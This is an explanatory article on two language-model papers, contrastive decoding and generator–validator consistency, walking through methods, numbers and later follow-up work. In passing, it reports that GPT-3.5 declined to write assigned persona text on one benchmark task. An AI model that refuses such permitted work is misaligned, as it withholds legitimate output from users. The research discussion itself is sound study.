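# Percy Liang and Xiang Lisa Li on language model consistency: contrastive decoding and the generator–validator gap

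## How language models choose words, and what consistency means

Percy Liang and Xiang Lisa Li are computer scientists who have worked together at Stanford University on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Li is the first author of two papers on problems that can arise in turning those probabilities into text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, improve a large model's prose by favouring words to which it gives a much higher probability than a small model does. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measure how often a model rejects its own answers, and then train it to be more consistent.

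Liang became a full professor of computer science on April 1, 2026, according to a Stanford list of appointments (2026), and directs the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, according to the homepage *Percy Liang*. Li was a PhD candidate under Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto in March 2025, when Li gave the Harvard talk *Controlling Language Models* (Li, 2025). Li and Liang worked together both before and after the contrastive decoding and consistency papers. They wrote *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) without other authors, and are two of the ten authors on *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Different teams wrote the contrastive decoding and consistency papers, though Hashimoto is also an author on both. Liang is fourth of eight authors on the first, five of whom worked outside Stanford, and last of five on the second.

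### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, each of which may be a whole word or part of one. In a podcast interview, Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI Chat*, Liang explained training with the unfinished sentence "Stanford was founded in". A new model's parameters are billions of random numbers. Training runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts those numbers so that it predicts each next word better. Liang said that filling in that blank well requires some information about Stanford, even though the task looks mundane.

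Suppose that a trained model, faced with Liang's sentence, gives a probability of 0.40 to "the", 0.35 to "1885", 0.15 to "California" and 0.06 to "1891", and spreads the remaining 0.04 over every other token in its vocabulary. (The numbers are invented, and each year counts here as one token.) To get the probability of a longer continuation, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

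$$p(x_1,\dots,x_m \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If "1885" has a probability of 0.35 and "by" has a probability of 0.60 after it, then "1885 by" has a probability of 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21. Over a few hundred tokens, the product becomes very small, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 0.35 is −1.05 and that of 0.60 is −0.51, so the log-probability of "1885 by" is −1.56. An outcome with probability 1 has a log-probability of zero, and less likely outcomes have lower values. Dividing the total by the number of tokens makes texts of different lengths comparable.

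Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. In its simplest form, it raises the log-probability of the wanted response given its prompt. Fine-tuning the imaginary model on "Stanford was founded in 1885" raises the probability of "1885" above 0.35 and lowers the total probability of the other candidates by the same amount, because the probabilities sum to one. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the effects spread well beyond the training examples, which makes fine-tuning both useful and risky. Li and Liang point out that ordinary fine-tuning modifies all of a model's parameters. Their alternative leaves those parameters unchanged and learns extra numbers, about 0.1% as many, that act like an invisible prefix to the prompt.

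After the first round of training, chatbots go through another that uses human preferences. In the method Liang described to Stanford Engineering, people compare two outputs and say which they prefer, and the training then makes outputs like the preferred one more likely. Liang explained that this step changes the weights of the same model and doesn't add a second set of parameters.

### Search, sampling and their opposite faults

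Decoding is the procedure that turns a language model's probabilities into text. It picks a token, appends it, runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities, and repeats. The same model can produce very different text under different decoding rules.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which in the example is "the". If the best token after "the" is "late", at 0.30, the two-token result has a probability of 0.12, lower than the 0.21 for "1885 by". Greedy decoding misses the better result because it discarded "1885" at the first step. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial texts at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both "the" and "1885", extends each, compares the totals, and ranks "1885 by" first. It can still miss the best continuation, since it never returns to texts it has dropped, but like greedy decoding, it is meant to find the most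 probable text.

Sampling instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The example would then continue with "California" about one time in seven. The problem is the remaining 0.04 of probability, which is spread over tens of thousands of poor candidates. Each is very unlikely, but together they come up about once in every 25 draws. Practical methods therefore remove the least likely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, only "the" and "1885" would remain, and their probabilities would be scaled up to 0.53 and 0.47. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.95, it would keep four tokens here, with a combined probability of 0.96.

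In practice, the size of the nucleus varies with the context. After "Percy and I are meeting at noon to go have lunch", a full stop is very likely, so the nucleus may shrink to one or two tokens, whereas top-k with the common setting of k = 50 still keeps fifty. In 2022 nucleus sampling was the standard choice for open-ended writing, such as continuing a story or a news article, which has no single right continuation.

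The search methods, greedy decoding and beam search, gave accurate results in tasks with a definite target, such as summarization, but fell into loops when continuing a story. Li and colleagues measured how many four-word sequences in the output were repeats when the decoder always chose the most probable token. The figure was 71% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 40% for GPT-3 Davinci, which is more than a hundred times larger. The models date from 2019 and 2020, and neither had been through the later training that makes a chatbot, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models people use in 2026. At the time, though, a hundredfold increase in size had reduced the looping without coming close to eliminating it.

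The decoding paper has a small piece of evidence that repetitive loops come from the goal of finding high-probability text, rather than from the search procedure getting stuck. The team scored three sorts of text drawn from Wikipedia material: repetitive text, the original human-written text, and text that a model had produced by sampling. The average log-probability per token was −0.79 for the repetitive text, −2.93 for the sampled text and −3.20 for the human text, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 45%, 5% and 4%. Over a hundred tokens, the gap between −0.79 and −3.20 makes the loop more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the human passage. A search that ended in a loop had therefore found very probable text, but that text was bad, so a better search algorithm with the same goal would not have helped.

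Human writers, after all, do not try to be predictable. A sentence in which every word is the expected one tells the reader nothing.

Sampling comes close to the human figure and avoids loops, but the text drifts off topic. The decoding paper gives an example from GPT-2 XL under nucleus sampling, with a prompt about a version of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* for Sega's 8-bit consoles. The continuation stays with the game for a couple of sentences, breaks into the header of an email, and ends up addressing a singer about a place in the music charts. Li and colleagues attribute such drift to unlucky draws that compound. Each bad token becomes part of the context from which the model predicts the rest. If one draw in a hundred were bad enough to send a passage off topic, about 92% of passages of 256 tokens, the length used in the paper's experiments, would contain at least one such draw.

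The team also measured drift by turning the prompt and the continuation into vectors that represent their meaning and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is higher when the two texts are about similar things. Sampled text from GPT-2 XL scored 0.56, and sampled text from GPT-3 Davinci scored 0.57. This measure is crude, since a text that just repeats its prompt would score well. Still, the close scores suggest that increasing model size reduced drift even less than it reduced repetition. Anyone who wanted long passages from a model of that period had to choose between repetitive text and text that wandered off topic.

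### Four meanings of consistency

A text that drifts from its subject is inconsistent in an everyday sense. The second paper uses the word differently, and the research literature has several other uses that are easy to confuse. In reviewing earlier work, Li and colleagues start from the general idea that a consistent model should reflect the same belief across different queries. Researchers differ in which queries they compare.

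The simplest way to check consistency is to ask a model the same question in two wordings. A model that answers "1885" to "When was Stanford founded?" should not answer "1891" to "What is the year of Stanford's founding?" Researchers have measured this kind of consistency and fine-tuned models to make more similar predictions across paraphrases.

Logical consistency concerns whether statements with different meanings can all be true together. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "Stanford is older than Caltech", it should give 0.2 to the denial. In work that the consistency paper cites, Collin Burns and colleagues used this rule to search a model's internal activity for a pattern in which the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to one, and Lukas Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions in chess evaluations, sports forecasts and legal judgments. Such checks can be done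 without knowing the correct answers, because two contradictory forecasts of a match, for example, cannot both be right.

"Self-consistency" is a way of choosing an answer, though the name misleads most people at first. The model works through a problem several times, with sampling so that the chains of reasoning differ, and the most common final answer becomes the output. If six chains out of ten end in "1885" and the rest give various other answers, the output is "1885". The procedure assumes that the chains will disagree and makes use of the disagreement, without asking the model whether "1885" is correct.

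The consistency paper compares a model's answer to a question with the same model's judgement of that answer. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT gave 15 for 7+8 and then marked "7+8=15" as false. The paper calls the prompt that asks for an answer the generator query and the prompt that asks for a judgement the validator query. Generator–validator consistency, or GV-consistency, is the share of cases in which the judgement matches the model's answer.

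A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, a model that answers "1891" to every wording of the question about Stanford is consistent across paraphrases, but it may still respond "False" to the statement that Stanford was founded in 1891. Meeting any of the four standards also doesn't make a model accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent while its generator and validator are both wrong.

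Calibration also differs from consistency. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Discussing HELM, a broad set of tests that the Center for Research on Foundation Models released in December 2022, Liang told Stanford Engineering that models "are confidently wrong a lot of the time". Liang had an earlier concern about robustness, and told the research company Imbue in *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024) that before GPT-3, systems at the top of the leaderboards "just fell apart" outside the domain of their tests. Both remarks are about reliability, but neither is about a model contradicting itself. A model could be confidently wrong and still be consistent, if it judged its wrong answer correct every time it checked.

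Both papers deal with the limits of the probability that a model gives to a text. The first shows that it is a poor guide to good prose, since repetitive loops score higher than human writing, and the second that it is a poor guide to the model's own later judgement. The probability of "15" after "what is 7+8?" and the probability of "True" after "7+8=15, True or False?" are separate quantities. Shared parameters make it likely that they will often agree, but training on next-token prediction doesn't require it. *Contrastive Decoding* changes the rule for picking tokens and leaves every parameter alone, while *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* changes the parameters by fine-tuning a model on those of its own answers and judgements that agreed.

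## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weak model from a strong one

Small language models repeat themselves and become incoherent more often than large ones. Li and colleagues used this weakness to design contrastive decoding, a method for choosing text. It uses a large model as the expert and a small one as the amateur, and neither needs further training. The team released the paper in October 2022 and published it at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Toronto in July 2023.

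Earlier methods had also subtracted one model from another. The closest one Li and colleagues cite is DExperts, a 2021 method that steered a model away from toxic language by contrasting a model trained on non-toxic text with one trained on toxic text. The team showed that an ordinary small model, with no special training, could serve as the model to subtract.

### The score and the plausibility constraint

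The score of a continuation is the difference between its two log-probabilities:

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the decoder can compute this difference one token at a time. A token scores above zero if the expert gives it a higher probability than the amateur. Repetitive text tends to score low because the amateur gives it a high probability too.

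On its own, the score can favour absurd tokens. In Li and colleagues' example, the text so far mentions Honolulu and Hawaii, and a good next token is "1961". The token "NetMessage" makes no sense there, and the expert gives it a probability of only 3×10⁻⁹. But the amateur gives it 8×10⁻¹⁴, tens of thousands of times lower. Since the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, "NetMessage" scores higher than every sensible word.

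The score can also penalise tokens that are obviously right. The models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, and a bad continuation can easily score higher. Small models get a lot of grammar and common sense right, and plain subtraction penalises what they get right along with their faults.

The team's remedy is the plausibility constraint. A token $x$ stays in the running only if

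$$p_{\text{expert}}(x) \ge 0.1 \times \max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w)$$

A candidate token's expert probability has to be at least a tenth of the top token's. "NetMessage" falls far short. The constraint also ensures that "orn" is chosen, because a rival would need a probability of at least 0.099 and all the other tokens together have only 0.01. In general, once the expert gives a token more than about 91%, no other token can pass and the amateur has no influence on the choice. When the expert is less certain, more candidates pass and the amateur matters more.

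Here is one full step:

| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Score | Passes the 0.04 cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hawaii" | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.4 | Yes |
| "1961" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.3 | Yes |
| "NetMessage" | 3×10⁻⁹ | 8×10⁻¹⁴ | 10.5 | No |

Both probabilities for "Hawaii" and the amateur's 0.01 for "1961" are invented. The others come from Li and colleagues, who print the last score as 10.6. The expert's highest probability is 0.40, so the cutoff is 0.04. That removes "NetMessage", and "1961" has the highest remaining score. Greedy decoding would have chosen "Hawaii", and sampling would have chosen "1961" only one time in ten.

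The full method applies beam search to these scores. At each step the decoder drops the implausible tokens, scores the rest, and keeps the five partial texts with the highest totals. The team also deliberately weakened the amateur. In the GPT-2 experiments they set its temperature to 0.5, which squares its probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. In the example, that would raise the amateur's preference for "Hawaii" over "1961" from 60:1 to 3,600:1. They also showed the amateur only the last token of the prompt, which raises the score of words that depend on the prompt's subject.

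### Why the difference might pick out good text

Li and colleagues offer two justifications. One comes from research on conversation that began with the philosopher Paul Grice, who described talk as cooperation between speaker and listener. A good speaker says things that are relevant and well put but the listener could not have guessed. The expert stands in for a knowledgeable speaker and the amateur for a less informed listener. The listener learns something from "1961" but nothing from a repeated "Hawaii".

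The other justification is mathematical. Suppose that a coin toss decides which model writes a passage, and a reader has to work out which one did. The probability that the expert wrote it is

$$\frac{p_{\text{expert}}}{p_{\text{expert}} + p_{\text{amateur}}}$$

This rises with the ratio of the two probabilities, so the highest-scoring text is also the most recognisable as the expert's. In the worked step, the figure is 40% for "Hawaii" and 91% for "1961", but 99.997% for "NetMessage". Recognisability therefore explains the score but not the constraint. The conversational account explains both, since a speaker who says "NetMessage" is being informative but not making sense.

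The team also found some direct evidence for the contrastive score. Their comparison of Wikipedia passages showed that models assign repetitive text a higher probability than human writing. When they applied the contrastive score to the same kinds of text, human writing came first with 0.62 per token, followed by sampled text with 0.59 and repetitive text with 0.21. The score clearly separates repetitive text from human writing, but it barely separates human writing from ordinary sampled text.

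### What the experiments found

The team gave the models the first 32 words of passages from news articles, Wikipedia and stories, and had them generate 256 more tokens. The main expert models were GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The amateur models were the smallest in the same families, each with roughly 100 million parameters. About 20 crowd workers who had passed a screening round compared pairs of continuations.

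The raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency, averaged over the three domains and two expert models. Contrastive decoding mostly scored higher on the automatic measures too. MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, and a score near 1 means the two sets look alike. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia prompts, contrastive decoding scored 0.92 and nucleus sampling 0.87. On the cosine measure of how well a text keeps to its prompt, contrastive decoding scored 0.69 and nucleus sampling 0.57.

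Contrastive decoding was weakest on stories. The diversity score, which falls as phrases repeat, was 0.83 for GPT-2 XL with contrastive decoding and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. The raters also found the nucleus-sampled stories more fluent, by 49.0% to 40.4%. With OPT-13B, the diversity scores were closer, at 0.89 and 0.93, and contrastive decoding was rated more fluent. Li and colleagues suggest that the method would keep improving with larger expert models. That may be right, but a comparison between two models from different families is weak evidence for a trend.

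The team also tested the method with parts removed or replaced. Without the plausibility constraint, MAUVE on the Wikipedia prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.01, while diversity rose to its maximum of 1.0 because the output was gibberish that didn't repeat. With a trigram model as the amateur, which predicts each word from the two before it, MAUVE was only 0.73. A weaker amateur is therefore not always better, because it has to make the same kinds of mistake as the expert, and a trigram model is too crude for that.

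Hiding the prompt from the amateur raised the automatic coherence score on Wikipedia to 0.69. When the amateur could see the whole prompt, the score was 0.60, close to the 0.57 for nucleus sampling. Human raters were almost evenly split, with 42.4% finding the hidden-prompt version more coherent and 40.4% preferring the other. This suggests that the cosine measure overstates at least part of the gain, though the raters' clear preference for contrastive decoding over nucleus sampling doesn't depend on that measure.

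The method failed on summarisation. With a small summarisation model as the amateur, its output overlapped less with reference summaries than ordinary beam search output did. Li and colleagues explain that in this task the most probable outputs of both models are already good, so the subtraction penalises good text. Contrastive decoding helps when highly probable text is bad, as in a looping story, and a user has to know in advance whether that is true of their task.

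### A rival method and a disagreement between measures

In November 2022, Su and Xu compared the method with a rival, contrastive search, in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*. Contrastive search uses a single model. It chooses among the few most probable tokens by weighing each one's probability against its similarity to the tokens already in the text, measured by how close the model's internal representations of them are. Li and colleagues had included contrastive search in their automatic tests but not in their human evaluations.

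Su and Xu took the GPT-2 XL texts that the first team had released and generated new ones with contrastive search. The automatic scores were split:

| Domain | MAUVE: decoding / search | Diversity: decoding / search | Raters' choice: decoding / search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 29.5% / 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 33.0% / 65.0% |
| Stories | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 32.0% / 67.0% |

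Four native speakers compared texts generated from 150 prompts and chose contrastive search about twice as often as contrastive decoding in all three domains, although contrastive search had the lower MAUVE score. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not track human preference. Su had helped to invent contrastive search, so a comparison by a neutral team would have been stronger evidence. Their raters also judged which text was more likely to be by a human, a different task from the one in the first study. Still, a two-to-one margin is hard to dismiss, and it weakens the case for contrastive decoding as the best method of its time. The first team's human results against nucleus sampling stand, but its high MAUVE scores are weaker evidence of quality than they seemed.

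The sample texts that Su and Xu print also show that contrastive decoding can fall into the loops it was meant to prevent. One story becomes a long run of "I", and a passage about the Korean War repeats the word "company" for several lines. The samples don't show how often this happens. The plausibility constraint may be part of the cause. Li and colleagues assumed that an expert would be very confident about easy tokens and less confident about bad habits, but inside a loop a model can become very confident about the next repetition. Once that confidence passes 91%, the constraint that preserved "unicorn" leaves the repeated word as the only candidate, so subtracting the amateur's score has no effect.

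### On topic and wrong

None of these tests checked whether the text was true. Li and colleagues suggest that the method should help with facts, because a large model has learned some that a small one hasn't, such as "1961" in their example. But the sample they chose to show the method's strengths contains many errors.

Contrastive decoding's continuation of the prompt about the 1991 *Sonic the Hedgehog* for Sega's 8-bit consoles, which nucleus sampling turned into an email, stays on the game throughout. The team rightly presents it as more coherent in content and style. In the generated text, the game came out in 1992 as an expansion pack to *Sonic CD*, which was not actually released until September 1993. The text also calls *Sonic CD* a port from the Genesis, though Sega made it for the Sega CD. It describes the 1991 game as a spiritual successor to "Sonic 3 & Knuckles", but *Sonic the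 Hedgehog 3* only appeared in February 1994.

The nucleus-sampled version has obviously gone wrong, but a reader would have to know the release dates of Sega games to find the errors in the contrastive decoding version. The raters' preference for contrastive decoding is good evidence that it produces more readable text, but it doesn't show whether that text is more accurate, and smoother prose may make the mistakes harder to catch.

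### From reasoning to training data, 2023 to 2026

The first large test beyond open-ended writing came from O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Mike Lewis was also the last author of the original paper. They softened the subtraction with an adjustable strength, β:

$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{expert}} - \beta \log p_{\text{amateur}}$$

At β = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and as β grows large it approaches the original method. The plausibility constraint stays in place. With Meta's LLaMA-65B as the expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, accuracy on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at β = 0.25. At β = 1 it dropped to 44.6%, which is worse than with no contrast.

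O'Brien and Lewis also tested factual recall, which the *Sonic* sample had left open. Contrastive decoding slightly lowered the score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, from 72.2 to 69.9. This is direct evidence against the hope that subtracting a small model would bring out the larger one's knowledge, though the models tested are now obsolete.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, apply the subtraction only where the model's confidence is low compared with its recent tokens. Instead of using a separate amateur, they have the same model make a second prediction from a damaged copy of its own reasoning, in which meaningless placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. The decoder subtracts that prediction from the normal one. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved from 67.91% to 71.67%, averaged over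 eight runs, or about one more problem in thirty. Tang and colleagues chose their thresholds on this same competition, which inflates the result, but the method also gained about three points on two other competitions with the settings unchanged.

*LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) also supports concentrating on difficult tokens. It studies models that run the same layers many times before each prediction, and its method subtracts an early pass from the final one. This raised one model's GSM8K accuracy by 3.18 points when applied to every token, and by 2.50 points when applied only to the 10.7% of tokens on which the model's successive passes had been unstable.

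Contrastive decoding can also produce training data. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a chat model as the expert and the same model before its chat training as the amateur. The subtraction should largely cancel the knowledge the two share and leave the instruction-following behavior that chat training added. The team generated answers to about 250,000 instructions this way and trained other models on them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.12 on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, after training on contrastive answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with 48.30 after training on Gemma's ordinary answers. The contrastive data gave better results than the ordinary answers in all nine pairings of teacher and student models. In eight of the nine, it also beat a stronger baseline, in which an AI judge picked the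 best of five ordinary answers to each instruction.

An AI judge rated the contrastive answers about as highly as the ordinary ones, so the gain probably didn't come from better prose. Ichinose and colleagues take this as a sign that the method isolates what chat training teaches. But WildBench also relies on an AI judge, so the result mainly shows how helpful the trained models' answers look, and only indirectly whether they are right.

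Every version with a separate amateur runs two models for each token. Li and colleagues described the extra time as very small, and O'Brien and Lewis estimated 3.25% more computation for their two models, which were of very different sizes. The slowdown in practice can be larger. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter expert ran about 1.3 times as fast alone as it did with a 1-billion-parameter amateur.

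To speed up decoding, Liu and colleagues add a very small component that guesses several tokens ahead. The expert and amateur then check the whole batch together and reject guesses that don't fit the contrastive probabilities, which leaves the distribution of the output unchanged. Across the main tests, this was on average 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as standard contrastive decoding. The same method also speeds up an expert working alone. On GSM8K, it ran at 2.55 times the speed of the contrastive baseline without the amateur and 1.75 times with it, so including the amateur made decoding nearly a third slower.

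## Measuring whether a model agrees with its own answers

Li and colleagues open their consistency paper with ChatGPT's contradictory responses about 7+8. People mostly send chatbots generator queries, which ask the model to produce something. Developers also use validator queries, which ask a model to judge an answer, to grade other models' output or supply feedback for training. When a developer has a model check its own work, the model's judgments need to be consistent with its answers.

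The team designed its test of whether a model agrees with its own answers so that the consistent verdict varies at random. If the test only asked the model to judge its answers and counted how often it labeled them correct, a model that labeled everything "correct" would score 100% regardless of what the answers were.

On three of the six tasks, they vary what the generator query requests. It asks at random for either a correct answer (r = 1) or an incorrect one (r = −1). If g(x, r) is the model's answer to question x, and its verdict v is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False", the pair is consistent when

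$$v(x, g(x,r)) = r$$

A model that always replies "True" is now consistent only when the generator query asked for a correct answer, which is about half the time. In the paper's arithmetic example, the generator query asks for a correct and an incorrect answer to 89541 − 9374, and the model gives 80167 and 98815. The validator query then shows the model one of these numbers, and the model is consistent if it replies "True" to 80167 or "False" to 98815.

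On the other three tasks, the validator query offers two options in random order. For example, when asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, the model gives "Walter" as its correct answer and "John" as a misleading one. It then chooses between the two names in a multiple-choice question, and its responses are consistent if it picks "Walter". A model that always chose option A would again score about 50%.

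| Task | What the model produces | What it then judges | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The answer to an addition or subtraction | Whether the answer is correct | The request |
| Plan arithmetic | A version of a sum, with one number changed to reach a new total | Whether the sum reaches the total | The request |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or harmful reply to a harmful question | Whether the reply is harmful | The request |
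| Factual questions | A correct and a misleading answer to a trivia question | Which answer is correct | The order |
| Style transfer | A rewrite of a sentence in a given style | Whether the original or the rewrite fits the style better | The order |
| Prompt prioritisation | A text on a set topic, in keeping with an assigned persona | Which of two personas is likelier to have written it | The order |

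### The scores of June 2023

The team tested three OpenAI models and Alpaca-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. All four are now obsolete, so the scores are of historical interest:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Plan arithmetic | 66.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Prompt prioritisation | 79.6% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
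| Factual questions | 89.6% | 86.9% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Style transfer | 92.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6% |
| Average | 79.1% | 77.0% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

The OpenAI averages cover only five of the six tasks. They leave out the one on harmful questions, because those models answered every such question with the same stock reply. Alpaca-30B would average 61.5% on the same five tasks. It scored close to chance (50%) on four of the six.

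GPT-4's scores ranged from 95.3% on factual questions to 52.0% on prompt prioritisation, so its average is a poor guide to its consistency in any particular use. GPT-3.5's first place also depends on that one task. On prompt prioritisation, it often declined to write the text and explained that its persona could not argue for such a thing. These refusals named the persona, which made the validator query very easy. Without that task, GPT-4 would lead with 81.8%, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 79.0%.

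A mismatch between the generator and the validator doesn't show which one was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the generator is prompted to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as a gun-control advocate, and it writes that the right to bear arms is critical. The validator then attributes the text to a supporter of the amendment. This counts as inconsistent, although the validator's answer was sensible and the generator made the error by not following its assigned persona.

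Some texts could fit both personas. Li and colleagues inspected 40 examples in which persona and topic were meant to conflict, and found that a text could reasonably satisfy both in 22.5% of them. Such examples make up half the task, so this ambiguity affects about 11% of it, far too little to explain GPT-4's 48% mismatch rate.

A model can also lose points when a query asks for an incorrect answer and the model gives the correct one by mistake, because an accurate verdict of "True" then counts as a mismatch. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use prompts that ask for incorrect responses, and they note that the later stages of training do not focus on such requests.

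Consistency also depends heavily on the format of the validator query. Alpaca-30B's consistency fell from 79.9% to 51.3% when the team replaced the multiple-choice version of the factual task with a true-or-false one. A model can rate "Walter" above "John" and still call "Walter" false when it appears alone.

### Training on the pairs that agree

Consistency fine-tuning uses the test as a filter for training data. The model first responds to a large set of generator queries, and then judges its own responses through the matching validator queries. The team discards every pair that is inconsistent and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so as to raise

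$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{generator query}) + \log p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{validator query})$$

Each remaining pair therefore supplies two training examples. If the model generates 80167 as the answer to 89541 − 9374 and then labels that answer "True", training makes both outputs more likely. Deliberately wrong answers are also kept if the model labels them "False". The procedure needs a set of questions but doesn't need the correct answers to them.

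The fine-tuned model then produces a new set of pairs, more of which agree, and the team trains the original model again on the new set. They repeat this for three rounds, using LoRA, which, like prefix-tuning, trains only a small number of added parameters.

Alpaca-30B's average consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round of training, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three, a total gain of 29 points. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 60% to 93%, which compares the 59.9% from the original test with the score after round two, under a different set-up. For the training experiments, the team had the model write out its working on the two arithmetic tasks (chain-of-thought prompting), which alone raised the average to 65.1%.

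Filtering produced that gain. As a control, the team fine-tuned the same model on all of its pairs, including the inconsistent ones, and consistency fell to 63.4%. They also kept every pair but labelled each one as consistent or inconsistent, and put the "consistent" label in front of each test prompt. Consistency reached only 69.1% with this method, compared with 85.9% for one round of filtering.

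Consistency also improved on material outside the training set. For a model trained on TriviaQA questions, it rose from 71.4% to 86.1% on Natural Questions, a different collection. On harmful questions about unfamiliar subjects, it rose from 75.3% to 89.9%. The paper also reports a rise from 65.9% to 87.1% on writing styles absent from training. It counts these as new tasks, but some are close to the training styles. The 40 training styles include "witty" and "playful", and the 12 test styles include "humorous" and "lighthearted".

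A model could also score well on the style task by learning to recognise rewritten text, whatever the style, because the consistent choice is always the rewrite. Shuffling the options doesn't prevent this. A separate test suggests that this shortcut doesn't fully explain the results. The team gave the validator pairs of Yelp reviews, one written to be positive and the other negative, and its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3% over the three rounds.

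Consistency rose only from 51.3% to 54.5% on the true-or-false version of the factual task, which is harder to reconcile with the headline result. On the multiple-choice version, it rose from 79.9% to 96.4%. Li and colleagues describe the two trends as similar. This is fair for validator accuracy, which improved by about four points on both versions, but not for consistency.

Results for the smaller Alpaca-7B were weaker. Its consistency rose on every task the team tried, but either the generator or the validator often got worse. On arithmetic, for example, consistency went from 50.4% to 86.4% and validator accuracy from 53.9% to 62.3%, while generator accuracy fell from 39.3% to 36.9%. In the 2023 version of the paper, Li and colleagues suggest that the small model's agreeing pairs were not good enough to learn from.

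### Whether agreement makes answers more accurate

The filter can improve accuracy only if agreeing pairs are right more often than the rest. Suppose that a model attempts 100 questions and gets 70 right, and that its validator judges 80% of answers correctly, whether they are right or wrong. It accepts 56 of the 70 right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 62 answers it accepts, 56 are right, which is 90%. Now suppose instead that the validator accepts 80% of right answers and also 80% of wrong ones:

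| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the generator's | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 90% |
| Accepts right and wrong answers equally often | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 70% |

In general, if the generator is right with probability a, and the validator accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the share of accepted answers that are right is

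$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

This exceeds a only when t is greater than f. The useless validator in the table also agrees with the generator more often, on 80 answers out of 100 instead of 62, so higher agreement can go with worse training data.

Randomly asking the model for wrong answers can reveal a validator that accepts everything, but not a model that rejects its deliberate mistakes and accepts its accidental ones. If such a model were right 70% of the time when it tried to answer correctly, it could be 100% consistent but only 70% accurate.

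Later research suggests that such shared errors are common. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and measured the gain from verification as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the generator's overall accuracy. In the example above, the gain is 20 points with independent errors and zero with the useless validator. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, and were smaller for factual recall than for mathematics. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers, and each accepted its own errors more readily than those of other models.

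In the consistency paper's arithmetic test, Alpaca-30B's generator was right in 66% of all pairs and 83% of the pairs where the validator agreed with it. The validator was right 72% of the time, so the second figure would also be 83% if the two made errors independently. The match may be partly luck, but keeping only the agreeing pairs clearly selected better answers. On factual questions, this filtering raised the average word overlap with the reference answer only from 0.39 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can check a sum by working through it again, but it has no similar way to check a name it gets wrong.

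The results of successive rounds also show consistency and accuracy coming apart:

| Alpaca-30B | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan arithmetic: consistency | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Plan arithmetic: generator accuracy | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
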